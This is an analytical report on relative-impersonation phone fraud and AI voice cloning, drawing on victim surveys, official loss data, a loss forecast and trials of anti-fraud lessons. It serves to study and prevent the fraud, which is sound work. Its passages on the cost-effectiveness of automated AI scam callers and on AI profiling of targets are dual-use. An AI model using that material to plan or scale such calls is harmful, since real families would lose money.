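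The number of calls a person receives can easily matter more than their personality. Suppose a cautious woman has a 2% chance of believing any one distress call, and her more credulous neighbour has a 5% chance. If the calls are independent, ten calls give the cautious woman an 18% chance of being deceived at least once, while three calls give her neighbour a 14% chance. In practice, someone who has recognised one false call will probably be warier of the next, at least if it uses the same story.

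## Family ties and living circumstances

Susceptibility to relative impersonation fraud depends partly on the victim's relationship with the person being impersonated. A woman may be easily deceived by an imitation of her grandson, but not by one of her husband if he is sitting next to her. A fake investment needs only a victim with money, while relative impersonation fraud also needs a third person whose emergency the victim would pay to end. The fraudster must be able to copy that person's voice or details, or get the victim to supply them. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* (Lam, Lau and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Hong Kong participant whose friend answered a call from somebody repeating "mom, mom". The friend got angry and hung up because she had no son, so a better imitation would not have deceived her.

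### Offender, target and guardian

In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which explains crime more by people's daily circumstances than by the character of criminals. They wanted to know why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War while living standards improved. Part of their answer was that more women went out to work and more people lived alone, leaving more homes unguarded. Under the theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian can be a neighbour, a relative or a bank clerk.

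A person's risk from a fake distress call depends partly on the relative being impersonated. Fraudsters can find a grandmother who has never been online through her grandson's public videos, however careful she is herself. The grandson is also her best protection, because he can end the fraud by answering his phone. The fraudster therefore has to keep her from reaching him, which is why scripts so often include a confiscated phone and a plea for secrecy.

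The theory doesn't predict how much each element matters, and the evidence for it in online crime is mixed. In research that Lam and colleagues review, visible people were more often victims of several online crimes, including identity fraud, but the value of the target and technical protection made little or no difference.

How easily a relative's voice can be copied probably depends more on whether any recordings are public than on how many. Cloning programs need only a short sample, so a student with three public videos may be nearly as easy to copy as one with three hundred, though the larger collection reveals more about friends, trips and habits. A fraudster also has to connect the voice to a grandparent's telephone number, so a public family tree or a tagged birthday photograph may matter as much as the recording. This is inference, because no study described here compares victims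 by how much their relatives post.

### Older single parents in an American survey

Parti (2023), in *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims*, used the theory to compare younger and older Americans. In an October 2020 survey of 2,589 adults, she described six frauds, including the grandparent scam, and asked whether people had experienced each in the past year. She expected people aged 55 and over who lived alone to be victims more often, because they had no relative at home to act as a guardian.

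Her test statistics imply that about 40% of older people counted as victims, whether or not they lived alone. Surprisingly, older single parents were victims significantly less often than other people their age, and less often than those who lived with both a partner and children.

That result is fragile. The same statistics imply that the survey included only 28 single parents aged 55 or over, six of whom counted as victims. At everyone else's rate, 11 or 12 would have been victims, so the finding rests on a difference of five or six people. Parti also made eight comparisons between living arrangements, and one or two of those can easily be "significant" by chance. Guardianship would be an odd explanation anyway, since the people with a partner and children at home had more potential guardians than the single parents did.

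The survey's grandparent question also asked only whether a person had received such a call. Parti mentions a screening question about financial victimisation, but her results define a victim as anyone who said yes to at least one of the six frauds. It is therefore unclear whether someone who recognised the fraud and hung up was counted as a victim. Of people under 55, 22.9% said yes to the grandparent question, compared with 6.2% of older people. Very few people under 55 have a grandchild old enough to ring and ask for bail, so many of the younger group must have been thinking of some other call or answering carelessly. Among those aged 55 and over, 10.3% of full-time workers and 4.3% of retired people reported a grandparent call. Workers may only have received more of these calls, so the difference can't show that they believe callers more readily.

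The survey's figures on asking for help have the same problem. Of the older victims, 64.1% had asked nobody for help, compared with 14.0% of the younger ones. This could mean that older victims were isolated or ashamed, but the count may also include people who recognised the call as fake at once and so had no reason to ask anyone.

### A son who spoke Shanghainese

Lam and colleagues held 23 focus groups in Hong Kong in the summer of 2023 with 142 people aged 55 or over. These can't give rates either, but they show what people noticed. One participant rejected a supposed son because the real one speaks Shanghainese to his parent, while most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese.

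If the son speaks Cantonese to his colleagues, a clone made from a public video could have sounded exactly like him and still used the wrong language with his parent. The caller failed because he didn't know which language the two speak together. A frightened parent may not notice that a nickname or a standing joke is missing, but the wrong language is hard to overlook.

In another family, a father thought the caller sounded very much like his son and passed the phone to his wife, who agreed. The published interview doesn't establish whether AI produced the voice or whether the couple paid. But it shows how little a second opinion can add when both people judge the same voice. The wife may also have been told that her son was on the line, so whatever fooled her husband was likely to fool her too.

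Another participant, worried about an eldest son living abroad, called a younger son, who called his brother and found that he was safe. The check worked because it brought in information the scammer did not control. A guardian who can reach the real relative offers much more protection than one who can only listen.

Two-thirds of the participants lived apart from their children. But the researchers recruited through centres and a community organisation for older people, so the most isolated older people are probably missing from the sample.

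### Confidence among Japanese victims

In 2018 Japan's National Police Agency ran the most direct survey on this fraud, questioning people who had received calls from fraudsters posing as relatives. *なお続くオレオレ詐欺の巧妙さ* (Kitamura, 2023) reports the results. Some respondents had lost money and some had seen through the call. A third group had believed the caller until relatives stopped them, and a fourth until staff at businesses such as banks, delivery firms and convenience stores stopped them.

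| Group | People | Had thought "I won't become a victim" | Had thought "probably not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money | 354 | 78.2% | 16.9% |
| Believed the caller, stopped by staff | 187 | 78.0% | 15.1% |
| Believed the caller, stopped by relatives | 130 | 71.5% | 16.2% |
| Saw through the call | 428 | 56.8% | 28.3% |

The two columns add up to almost exactly the 95.2% and 85.1% that Ueno and colleagues cite, but these totals hide most of the difference. Firm confidence was 21 points more common among people who lost money than among people who saw through the call. With groups of this size, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though hindsight could explain it.

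The three groups who believed the caller resemble one another, so confidence seems to go with believing the call. Whether believers then lost money depended on someone else stepping in. The survey can't show how often relatives or shop staff step in, because the group sizes reflect whom the police could question.

Of the victims who had been confident, 57.0% had trusted themselves to recognise a relative's voice or spot a lie. This comes closer than other surveys to measuring confidence in recognising voices, although it also includes confidence in spotting lies. A further answer, that the fraud had nothing to do with them, was given by 38.9%. Kimura (2022), in *特殊詐欺対策研究における詐欺脆弱性認知をめぐる課題についての一考察*, criticises the original question because "I won't become a victim" can mean either "nobody will call me" or "I would see through it", and these beliefs call for different remedies. Oddly, 9.5% of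 the confident victims had felt safe because they always consulted somebody.

Women made up 83.6% of the victims. In a 2020 survey of people aged 60 and over that Kitamura cites, 5.3% of women and 3.3% of men said that someone posing as their child or grandchild had contacted them in the past year. At those rates, women would make up about 62% of the people contacted if there were equal numbers of men and women. Women outnumber men at these ages, which would explain some of the remaining gap. Sons in trouble may also be more likely to call their mothers, which would make mothers the natural targets for this lie, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

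### How often they talk

In June 2019 the Japanese government adopted a plan against "it's me" fraud that stresses regular contact within families (Maruyama, 2019, an official at the police agency). This emphasis is reasonable because a mother who spoke to her son this morning knows how he sounds and where he is, and has his current number.

Very little direct evidence exists. Kagoshima Prefectural Police asked people who had lost money to phone fraud in 2023 about their circumstances. Of 38 victims who lived alone, 25 answered a question about contact with their children. Seven were in touch at least weekly and seven about monthly, while 11 had no contact or no children. The last category is almost useless for judging neglect, because a quarter of the victims surveyed were under 40 and many of those living alone may have been childless. The survey also covered every kind of phone fraud and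 had no comparison group, so it shows only that people in weekly contact with their children can still be defrauded.

Contact could also help by exposing a scam while it is still under way. Maruyama describes a common Japanese script that takes two days. On the first, the "son" calls to say he has a cold and a new phone number. On the second, he says he has lost a bag containing his company's money and needs help before the day ends. Any ordinary call from the real son between the two could reveal the lie.

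If a son calls at random times, once a day on average, the chance that he calls at least once in any 24 hours is roughly 63%. If he calls twice a year, it is about 0.5%. If a scammer gets the cash within three hours of a distress call, even the son who calls daily would interrupt the scam only about 12% of the time.

The first call may also stop the victim from reaching her real son. Japan Post Bank describes a woman in her fifties who noticed that the voice seemed wrong and questioned the caller. He told her it wasn't an "it's me" fraud, and she reasoned that a criminal would never mention the fraud by name. She replaced her son's number in her phone with the one the caller gave her, and transferred ¥980,000 the next day. If she had then tried to call her son from that entry, she would have reached the fraudster.

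Families who talk often may still never have discussed fraud. Yamanashi Prefectural Police found that 51% of 65 phone-fraud victims in 2023 had never discussed this kind of fraud with their family, and only 4% had discussed it and agreed on a precaution. Without the same figures for people who escaped, this can't show that talking would have protected the victims.

### Living alone, and having someone to ask

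A person who lives alone has nobody to overhear the call. In a survey by Nara Prefectural Police, 36% of 81 people who lost money to phone fraud in 2021 lived alone, compared with 22% of 89 who contacted the police before losing anything. Only 10% of the victims had consulted somebody, compared with 38% of those who lost nothing. In the police's survey for 2022, these figures were 6.7% and 44.1%.

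These comparisons exaggerate the value of asking, because everyone in the second group had contacted the police and so was someone who seeks help. The difference in living arrangements also falls just short of statistical significance. Osaka Prefecture surveyed 1,000 residents aged 60 and over and found no significant difference in experience of fraud between those who lived alone and those who lived with others. But only about 13 had been victims and about 31 had nearly been, so the survey would probably have missed even a large effect.

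Loneliness is also distinct from living alone. Psychologists working with Aichi Prefectural Police compared 397 fraud victims with 84 people who had seen through a fraud. The victims felt lonelier, for example when asked whether anyone understood them. The fraud itself may have made some of them lonely. If loneliness comes first, it could keep a person on the phone with a stranger and make a supposed grandson's call especially welcome.

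Ibaraki Prefectural Police questioned offenders who had posed as police on the phone. The offenders said that people who lived alone or had nobody to consult were among the easiest to deceive. They felt hopeful when someone listened and asked questions, and near the end they kept the line open so that the victim couldn't talk to anyone else. A caller usually can't know beforehand who lives alone, but may find out during the conversation.

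Having someone nearby helps only if the victim talks to them. Nagano Prefectural Police surveyed 226 people who lost money to phone fraud in 2025, and about 90% had consulted nobody before paying. The main reason, given by about 70%, was that they believed the caller, so most evidently saw no need to consult anyone. About 10% had obeyed an instruction to tell no one. Even someone who hears the story may not help. In Florida, Sharon Brightwell's grandson heard it and was as frightened as she was.

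Parti cites an analysis of 53 American cases in which people defrauded by strangers were more often childless and without relatives nearby than people exploited by their own family. That comparison can't establish that relatives protect against fraud by strangers, since people without relatives can't be exploited by them. Having no family removes people who might prevent relative impersonation fraud, but it also removes most of the people a fraudster could impersonate. The people most at risk are probably those who love a relative they seldom speak to and have nobody else close enough to tell about the fraudster's call.

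### People who rely on voices, and families abroad

Blind people may rely more than others on voice to recognise relatives. No experiment described here has tested whether this makes them better at noticing a cloned voice or easier to deceive with a good one. The closest study is *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026), which examined identity checks for American government services rather than family calls. It drew on interviews with 16 blind or low-vision people and an analysis of 219 posts on the online forum Reddit. Interviewees saw AI both as an important aid and as a growing means of identity fraud.

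Oommen and Sharma review earlier research which found that blind people often rely on trusted relatives, carers or volunteers for tasks involving private information, because the standard tools don't work for them. Such a helper is a capable guardian, but if a blind man's niece already handles his bank letters, a call in her voice asking him to approve a payment would seem ordinary, and the fraudster might not need to invent an emergency. He also can't check her face on a video call, though faked video makes that check less reliable for everyone. The same reasoning applies to people who are losing their sight late in life or who can't read messages easily.

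Living in different countries can make a family easier to deceive in some ways and harder in others. An unfamiliar number is normal when a daughter travels, and parents may know little about foreign police or courts. Because of time differences, the real son may be asleep when his parents try to reach him. Families who regularly send money abroad may also find an urgent transfer less strange. But many such families speak often, and in a language or dialect that the caller may not know. The only evidence is one Hong Kong participant with a son overseas, who escaped because a second son knew how to reach his brother, so it is unknown whether migrant families in general are more or less at risk.

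Distance can matter within one country too. Kimura describes a survey of 99 older Japanese people in which women with relatives living elsewhere felt more at risk of fraud. They may be right, but feeling at risk could also make them more careful.

### Two grandmothers

The table compares what would happen to two grandmothers if a fraudster posed as their grandson. One speaks to him every day, and the other hears from him twice a year. Both love him and have the same savings.

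| What happens | Speaks daily | Hears twice a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| She notices a human impostor's voice | Likely | Less likely | Inference from experiments with natural voices |
| She notices a good clone | Possible | Less likely | Inference |
| She knows where he really is | Usually | Rarely | Inference |
| He happens to ring within a day | 63% | 0.5% | Calculation for calls at random times |
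| She checks with him | More natural | Possibly awkward | Interviews with victims point this way |
| She would pay if she believed the story | Probably | Probably | Inference |

The second grandmother has one protection that the first lacks, because she may wonder why a grandson who hardly ever rings has called her instead of his parents. But the caller usually begs her not to tell them, which explains why he chose her and also keeps her quiet.

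Some invented figures show how a clone could change the comparison. Suppose a human impostor's voice convinces 5% of close grandmothers and 30% of distant ones, while a clone convinces 40% and 50%. Suppose also that, among those convinced by the voice, 20% of the close grandmothers and 50% of the distant ones accept the story and pay without checking. The human impostor then succeeds with 1% of close grandmothers and 15% of distant ones, and the clone with 8% and 25%.

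On these assumptions, cloning multiplies the close grandmother's risk by eight, but the distant one is still about three times as likely to pay. The least certain figure is the 20% of close grandmothers who pay without checking once the voice has convinced them. It assumes that daily contact still helps at that point, because a close grandmother knows her grandson's plans and would naturally ring him back. If terror removed that advantage and half of those convinced paid without checking, as with the distant grandmothers, the clone would succeed with 20% of all close grandmothers, almost as many as the 25% of distant ones.

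## How much is lost and how much more may be

Even if a voice clone makes a grandmother eight times as likely to be deceived, a country will lose little money to such calls if few grandmothers receive them. Official statistics are a poor guide to how many do, because agencies count complaints, and most of their categories combine impersonation of relatives with other crimes.

### What the official totals count

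The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. The label means only that a complaint mentions AI. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses. The report puts losses from distress scams at a little over $5 million, but it is unclear whether this covers every distress scam reported to the bureau or only those in which the victim mentioned AI.

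On either reading, the true total must be much higher. Prosecutors estimate that the Montreal group alone took $21 million between 2021 and 2024. That is at least $5 million a year, about as much as the FBI recorded for the whole United States in 2025.

Some distress calls probably appear elsewhere in the FBI's tables, because each complaint gets only one crime type. Grandparent scams share a category with romance fraud, which had $929 million in losses. A supposed kidnapping, like the one in Deborah Del Mastro's call, might count as extortion, and a false police officer demanding bail might count as government impersonation. The breakdown of AI complaints by crime type also leaves out about 8,900 complaints and $95 million, since it adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

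The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) lists 34,377 reports of impostors posing as relatives or friends in 2024, about 4% of all impostor reports, compared with 37,340 in 2022 and 33,759 in 2023. The number fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, even though convincing voice clones became cheap and easy to obtain. This is evidence against a sudden surge before 2025, although the fraud could have become more successful without becoming more common. The FBI's figures can't show a trend because the bureau did not label complaints as involving AI before 2025.

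The FTC's release on 2025 gives no dollar figure for family-and-friend impostors, but subtracting the losses to other impostors gives a rough limit. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors, including nearly $1 billion to business impersonators and about $920 million to government impersonators, according to the FTC. They lost another $1.48 billion to romance scams, which the agency also counts as impostor scams. (An alert from the FTC (2026) gives this figure as "$1.48 million", evidently a misprint, since the agency received more than 59,000 reports of romance scams in 2024.) That leaves about $100 million for family-and-friend and tech-support impostors together. Rounding alone could put the remainder between $40 million and $200 million, and it could be larger because some reports count under two headings. Even so, family-and-friend impostors very probably took less than a tenth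 of the $3.5 billion.

The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together, because both may include the same loss. A victim may complain to both agencies. The FTC's database also takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

Japanese police recorded ¥142.3 billion in special-fraud losses in 2025, but much of that went to criminals posing as police officers, so the total can't serve as an estimate of losses to those posing as relatives.

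### Unreported losses and unrecognised AI

Victims of scammers who impersonate relatives nearly always discover the fraud, usually as soon as they speak to the real relative. Those who don't report it probably feel ashamed or believe the money is gone for good. Some tell only the local police, whose records may never reach a national database.

Estimates of how much fraud goes unreported vary widely. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to all kinds of fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, or 4.5 to 40 times as much, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*. For 2024, the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) estimated losses of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, against $2.4 billion reported.

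The main difficulty is with large losses, because "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood", according to the agency. Only 6% of the older victims in the 2025 figures lost $100,000 or more, but they accounted for 70% of the money, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). That is about $2.1 billion of the $3 billion total.

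Estimates of the total loss depend heavily on which victims complain and how many, as two hypothetical cases show. If everyone who lost at least $100,000 complained, but only one in 13 of the other victims did, the true total would be about $14 billion. If only one victim in 40 complained, whatever the size of the loss, it would be $120 billion.

Neither rate necessarily applies to distress calls, which usually take less money than investment fraud does. If Americans reported $50 million in family-and-friend losses, multiplying by 4.5 would give a true loss of $225 million, and multiplying by 40 would give $2 billion.

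It is even harder to tell how much of the loss involves AI, because victims can miss a clone or suspect one where there was none. In 2025, 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI were AI-related, compared with 12% of the scams in the Gallup survey.

The FBI points out that total investment-fraud losses were more than $8 billion, compared with $632 million in complaints that mentioned AI. It infers from this gap that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The FBI may be right, but the gap could also exist because most of those fraudsters did not use AI.

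### Two widely quoted estimates

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is the FBI's total of $20.877 billion multiplied by 7.1. The same multiplier raises cryptocurrency losses from $11.4 billion to $80.7 billion and AI losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

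Multiplying reported losses by 7.1 assumes that victims report about 14% of the money they lose, whatever the crime. There is no reason to expect the same rate for a hacked company and a grandmother who gave $9,000 to a courier. The estimate also shows the same percentage growth as the FBI's figures, because it multiplies both years by the same number. The $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud is already part of the $148.2 billion, because AI is a label on complaints in the FBI's total. The summary is therefore wrong to describe this fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion".

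McAfee's 2023 survey is the source of the claim that one person in four has encountered an AI voice scam. The company questioned about 7,000 adults in seven countries. Around 10% said they had experienced one, and another 15% said someone they knew had. "One in four" combines the two groups, so it can count the same incident many times if several friends of one target report it.

The two answers are also hard to reconcile. If 10% of people had received such a call, and everyone knew just 20 others well enough to hear about it, about 88% would know somebody who had received one. People may rarely talk about these calls, or many of the 10% may have wrongly believed the call used AI, which they usually could not check. Both answers measure exposure to these calls rather than losses from them.

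### The forecast as a product

Since the totals are so uncertain, a forecast is easier to examine if it is broken into parts:

Annual loss = contacts made × share reached × share accepting the identity × share paying × average loss

Each share is a proportion of the people left after the previous step. The share who pay are those who both believe the story and hand over the money.

Suppose fraudsters try to contact Americans by phone or message 100 million times a year, and 10% of the attempts reach someone who responds. If 5% of those 10 million people believe they are dealing with a relative or friend, and 10% of those who believe it pay an average of $5,000, then 50,000 people lose a total of $250 million a year.

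All five numbers are assumptions, but the estimate of 50,000 victims they produce is compatible with the FTC's reports. In 2024, 22% of people who reported an impostor had lost money. If the same was true of the 34,377 reports of impostors posing as family or friends, about 7,600 people reported a loss. That would mean about 15% of the 50,000 victims reported their loss. Other combinations of numbers would fit equally well.

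A forecast of total losses has to use the mean loss per victim, but headlines often give the median. For impostor scams in 2024 the median was $800, while the mean was about $16,000 ($2.95 billion divided by the number of people who lost money). Using the median would make the forecast too low by a factor of about 20. The example assumes a mean below $16,000 because many romance scammers and false bank officials take a victim's savings over weeks, while a distress caller usually asks for bail. The Dominican callers, who had cash collected in person, averaged about $12,500.

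The table changes one number at a time and keeps the other four at their starting values. The ranges are guesses about what could happen within a few years.

| Term | Starting value | Possible range | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts made | 100 million | 50 million to 1 billion | $125 million to $2.5 billion |
| Share reached | 10% | 5% to 12% | $125 million to $300 million |
| Share accepting the identity | 5% | 4% to 15% | $200 million to $750 million |
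| Share paying | 10% | 5% to 15% | $125 million to $375 million |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $2,000 to $10,000 | $100 million to $500 million |

Doubling any of the five factors doubles the loss, so the most important factors are those that can grow most. The number of contacts could raise the loss most because software could multiply it by ten. The share of people reached has less room to grow because some people ignore unknown callers. Better clones would raise the share who believe the caller's claimed identity above 5%, but many of the other 95% have no relative of the right age or know where that relative is.

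That share could rise well above 15% if fraudsters chose their targets better. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested software that researched people and then wrote each of them a personal phishing email. The software produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. If similar software could reliably match grandparents with their grandchildren and raise the share to 30%, losses in the example would reach $1.5 billion with no extra calls. This is probably harder than profiling someone for an email, because the fraudster must identify the grandchild and obtain both a recording of the grandchild's voice and the grandparent's telephone number.

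### What an hour of calling earns

Heiding and colleagues, who ran an experiment on 4,100 Americans, also estimated the hourly profit from scam calls. A human caller paid at US wages would lose the fraudster $27 an hour. Automated callers using the voice systems Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make $1 to $3 an hour, while those using Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI would lose money. Building an automated caller would cost about $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour.

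The researchers calculated how many days of continuous calling each profitable system would need to repay that cost. Dividing $16,120 by the hours in those days gives each system's hourly profit, which is the basis for the table's break-even times under other patterns of use.

| Voice system | Published break-even | Implied hourly profit | One line, 8 hours a day | 100 lines, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
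| ElevenLabs | 226 days | $2.97 | 678 days | 2.3 days |
| Gemini | 282 days | $2.38 | 846 days | 2.8 days |
| Sesame | 655 days | $1.03 | 1,965 days | 6.6 days |

The published break-even times assume a single telephone line in use 24 hours a day. This is unrealistic because few people answer at three in the morning and nobody would build such a system to make one call at a time. With 100 lines, the fraudster would recover the cost in less than a week if each line still earned as much. The break-even time therefore depends far more on the number of lines than on the choice of voice system.

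The hourly profits in the table are less certain than they look. The margin is $1 to $3, so a small error in the share of people who pay could turn a profit into a loss. The experiment recorded only what people said they would do.

The loss of $27 an hour for human callers describes existing fraud poorly, because criminals have run distress-call centres for years and made millions. Their callers need not earn US wages. A full-time caller paid $5 an hour costs about $10,000 a year, which a single victim losing the Dominican average of $12,500 would cover. Couriers, managers and telephone lines also cost money, but the callers' wages alone clearly do not make the crime unprofitable.

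Heiding, the lead researcher, has answered a similar objection by citing the team's earlier work on email, in which AI was more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. But AI can beat human scammers on cost more easily in email, because generating a message costs almost nothing, while a voice system costs money for every minute of conversation.

### Cheaper calls and poorer targets

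Distress calls already pay when the victim has savings. What cheap automation could change is who else is worth calling.

A fraudster profits only if conversations bring in more money on average than they cost. Suppose a conversation lasts 15 minutes and one person in 1,000 pays. A human caller at $5 an hour costs $1.25 per conversation, so victims must pay at least $1,250 on average to cover the caller's wages. Software at an assumed $1 an hour costs 25 cents per conversation, which lowers the required payment to $250.

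Many people who couldn't raise $10,000 for bail could send $500. Among people in their twenties who reported losing money to fraud in 2024, the median loss was $417. To deceive a 25-year-old, a scammer would need a different story from the grandson in jail, such as a younger brother stranded without his wallet or a friend who can't pay the rent. Losing $400 could hurt someone with little money more than losing $10,000 would hurt a wealthy retiree, but it would add little to national loss figures.

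Small thefts are already common. According to Quartz (2026), about four in five of the people who reported an impostor to the FTC in 2025 had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. Automation could make calls almost as cheap as "Hi Mum" messages for stealing modest sums, but collecting the money would also have to be cheap. Sending a driver across a city for $400 would not be worthwhile, so these frauds would depend on payment apps, gift cards and bank transfers.

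### The case for a large rise

The argument that AI will greatly increase losses from relative impersonation fraud needs all of these premises:

1. Automated callers persuade people about as well as human callers do.
2. Automated calls are much cheaper.
3. A shortage of affordable callers is what now limits the number of calls.
4. Criminals will use the extra calls for this fraud and not for a more profitable one.
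5. They can collect money from many more victims.
6. People won't become suspicious fast enough to cancel out the increase.

Limited evidence suggests that AI can be persuasive enough to help fraudsters. In the email experiment, 54% of people clicked the link in a message that AI had written without human help, the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email. However, the experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than paying bail. In the voice experiment, some AI callers, especially those using Sesame, were rated similarly to human callers, but a caller faking an emergency must also respond convincingly to a frightened relative's unexpected questions.

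Automated calls are very likely to be cheaper than calls by people on ordinary wages, but it is less certain that wages are what limits the fraud. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to run cryptocurrency investment scams. Software would save such groups less money than it would save an employer who pays wages. A shortage of skilled callers may limit the fraud more. A caller who poses as an American grandson has to sound like one, and the Dominican call centres needed English-speaking staff. Software removes that requirement for criminals anywhere, and could also let them target countries whose languages few foreign fraudsters speak.

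Criminals also have more lucrative uses for an automated caller. The AI-related investment complaints to the FBI in 2025 averaged about $145,000 each, and tech-support complaints of all kinds averaged about $45,000. An investment fraud takes weeks of conversation, which used to be a reason to prefer a quick distress call, but software can hold long conversations with little human labor.

This objection would be stronger if fraudsters had to choose between scams. A human caller can tell only one story at a time, but a program can use one script for investors and another for grandparents, so a more profitable scam need not displace a less profitable one. Scams are more likely to compete for couriers and bank accounts. The FBI received about 725 complaints of scams in which couriers collected cash or gold, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 each. A gang with a reliable courier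 has little reason to send him to collect $10,000 in bail money if he could collect gold bars instead.

Collecting the money is therefore probably the tightest limit on losses. Fraudsters can easily add a hundred telephone lines, but each payment needs a courier, an account in somebody's name or some other route that the authorities haven't closed. Police can arrest couriers, and banks may stop transfers. Cryptocurrency kiosks, which turn banknotes into digital currency, loosen this limit because victims deposit the cash themselves. Reported losses involving these kiosks reached $389 million in 2025, up 58% in a year, though this figure covers every kind of fraud.

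Fraudsters would call the most promising targets first, so each additional million calls would go to people less likely to pay. More calls would also make people more suspicious, and someone who stops answering unknown numbers can't be fooled by a call from one, however good the voice clone. But suspicion of strangers does little against a relative's hijacked account or spoofed number.

To combine these effects in the earlier example, suppose that contacts increase tenfold to 1 billion, but only 6% of them reach someone because more people ignore calls and messages. Better clones raise the share who accept the identity from 5% to 8%. Suspicion and difficulty collecting payments cut the share who pay from 10% to 6%, and poorer targets bring the average loss down from $5,000 to $2,000. The number of victims then rises nearly sixfold, from 50,000 to 288,000, but the money lost little more than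 doubles, from $250 million to $576 million. Fraudsters would have to collect almost 800 payments a day, compared with about 140 before.

On this evidence, American losses from relative impersonation fraud are more likely to double or triple by the end of 2029 than to rise tenfold, and the number of victims will probably grow faster than the money lost. A tenfold rise has perhaps one chance in ten, because it would require either an easy way to collect large sums from hundreds of thousands of people or software that reliably matches families, voices and telephone numbers. Losses could also stay roughly level if fraudsters find that automated calls pay better in other frauds. The FTC's annual count of family-and-friend reports should give an early indication. If it stays near 34,000, a large rise in calls is unlikely to have occurred.

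## Warnings, training, code words and calling back

If software lets fraudsters make many more calls, losses will depend even more on how people respond when they answer. People can learn to recognise fraud, or they can have a way to check who is calling. Several controlled trials have tested lessons about fraud. None of those described here tested a code word, a secret word that relatives or friends agree in advance to prove identity, but such a check has the clear advantage that nobody has to judge a voice or a story correctly for it to work.

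### Trials of warnings and lessons

In 2014 Scheibe and colleagues published an experiment with Americans who had already fallen for telemarketing fraud. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020), the researchers did not ask for consent, so the participants had no reason to expect a test. Volunteers from an AARP call centre rang some of them to warn them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later a research assistant rang and falsely offered help in applying for a government grant, for a fee of $279. People only had to accept a package containing information and an invoice, not pay during the call.

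The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* found that warning people about the same scam or a different one made them less likely to accept without hesitation. The same-scam warning also increased firm refusals. Oddly, that warning worked only at two weeks, while the warning about a different scam still worked at four. People may remember the general idea of a warning for longer than its details, but the result could also be due to chance.

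Online lessons can have a large effect that soon disappears. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave some of their 1,976 American participants a three-minute video about the tactics of investment fraudsters, and others the same information as text. Three months later, half of the people in these two groups received a reminder in the other format. The table shows how willing people were to invest, on a scale from 1 to 10.

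| Lesson | Frauds, at once | Honest offer, at once | Frauds, after six months | Honest offers, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Both, three months apart | – | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, either lesson cut willingness to invest in the frauds by about 40%. Six months later, a lesson without the reminder had no detectable effect, and a lesson with it had only about a quarter of its original effect. The lessons also made people slightly warier of the honest offer, but this had worn off by six months.

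The reminder did almost nothing for the third of participants with the lowest scores on tests of cognitive ability. Six months later, people in that group who had only read the text thought a loss from the frauds was less likely than people who had received no lesson did. That odd result comes from one of many comparisons and may not replicate. The reminder's lack of benefit is more worrying, because people with dementia were especially likely to believe the agency that Yu and colleagues invented.

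A game may teach people to recognise scams better than videos and written tips do. Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested one, *ShieldUp!*, in a study of 3,000 people in India. For about 15 minutes, players went through imitation scams and learned to recognise tactics such as urgency, false authority and appeals to emotion. A second group watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a third played an unrelated game. The *ShieldUp!* players improved more at recognising scams than both other groups. The researchers describe the effect as moderate compared with the unrelated game, and smaller for the videos and tips.

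The improvement lasted at least 21 days. Both lessons had also made people more suspicious of genuine discounts and cashback offers, but that suspicion had faded by then. The researchers seem to have retested only the two groups that had received a lesson, so some of the lasting improvement may have come from taking a similar test three times.

Simple tips can make people more suspicious without improving their judgement. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) showed 1,000 Kenyans 12 text messages, some fraudulent and some genuine. Halfway through, half of the participants saw common advice, such as to beware of spelling mistakes and unknown senders. This group then caught more scams but also rejected more genuine messages, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, although they became more confident. The tips seemed to help only people with more education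 or more experience of digital finance.

Kubilay's team used no genuine messages from relatives or friends, because nobody can be sure that such a message is genuine without knowing the circumstances. Parents who receive a "Hi Mum" message have the same difficulty, since either a daughter or a thief could have written "I've broken my phone and need to pay a bill".

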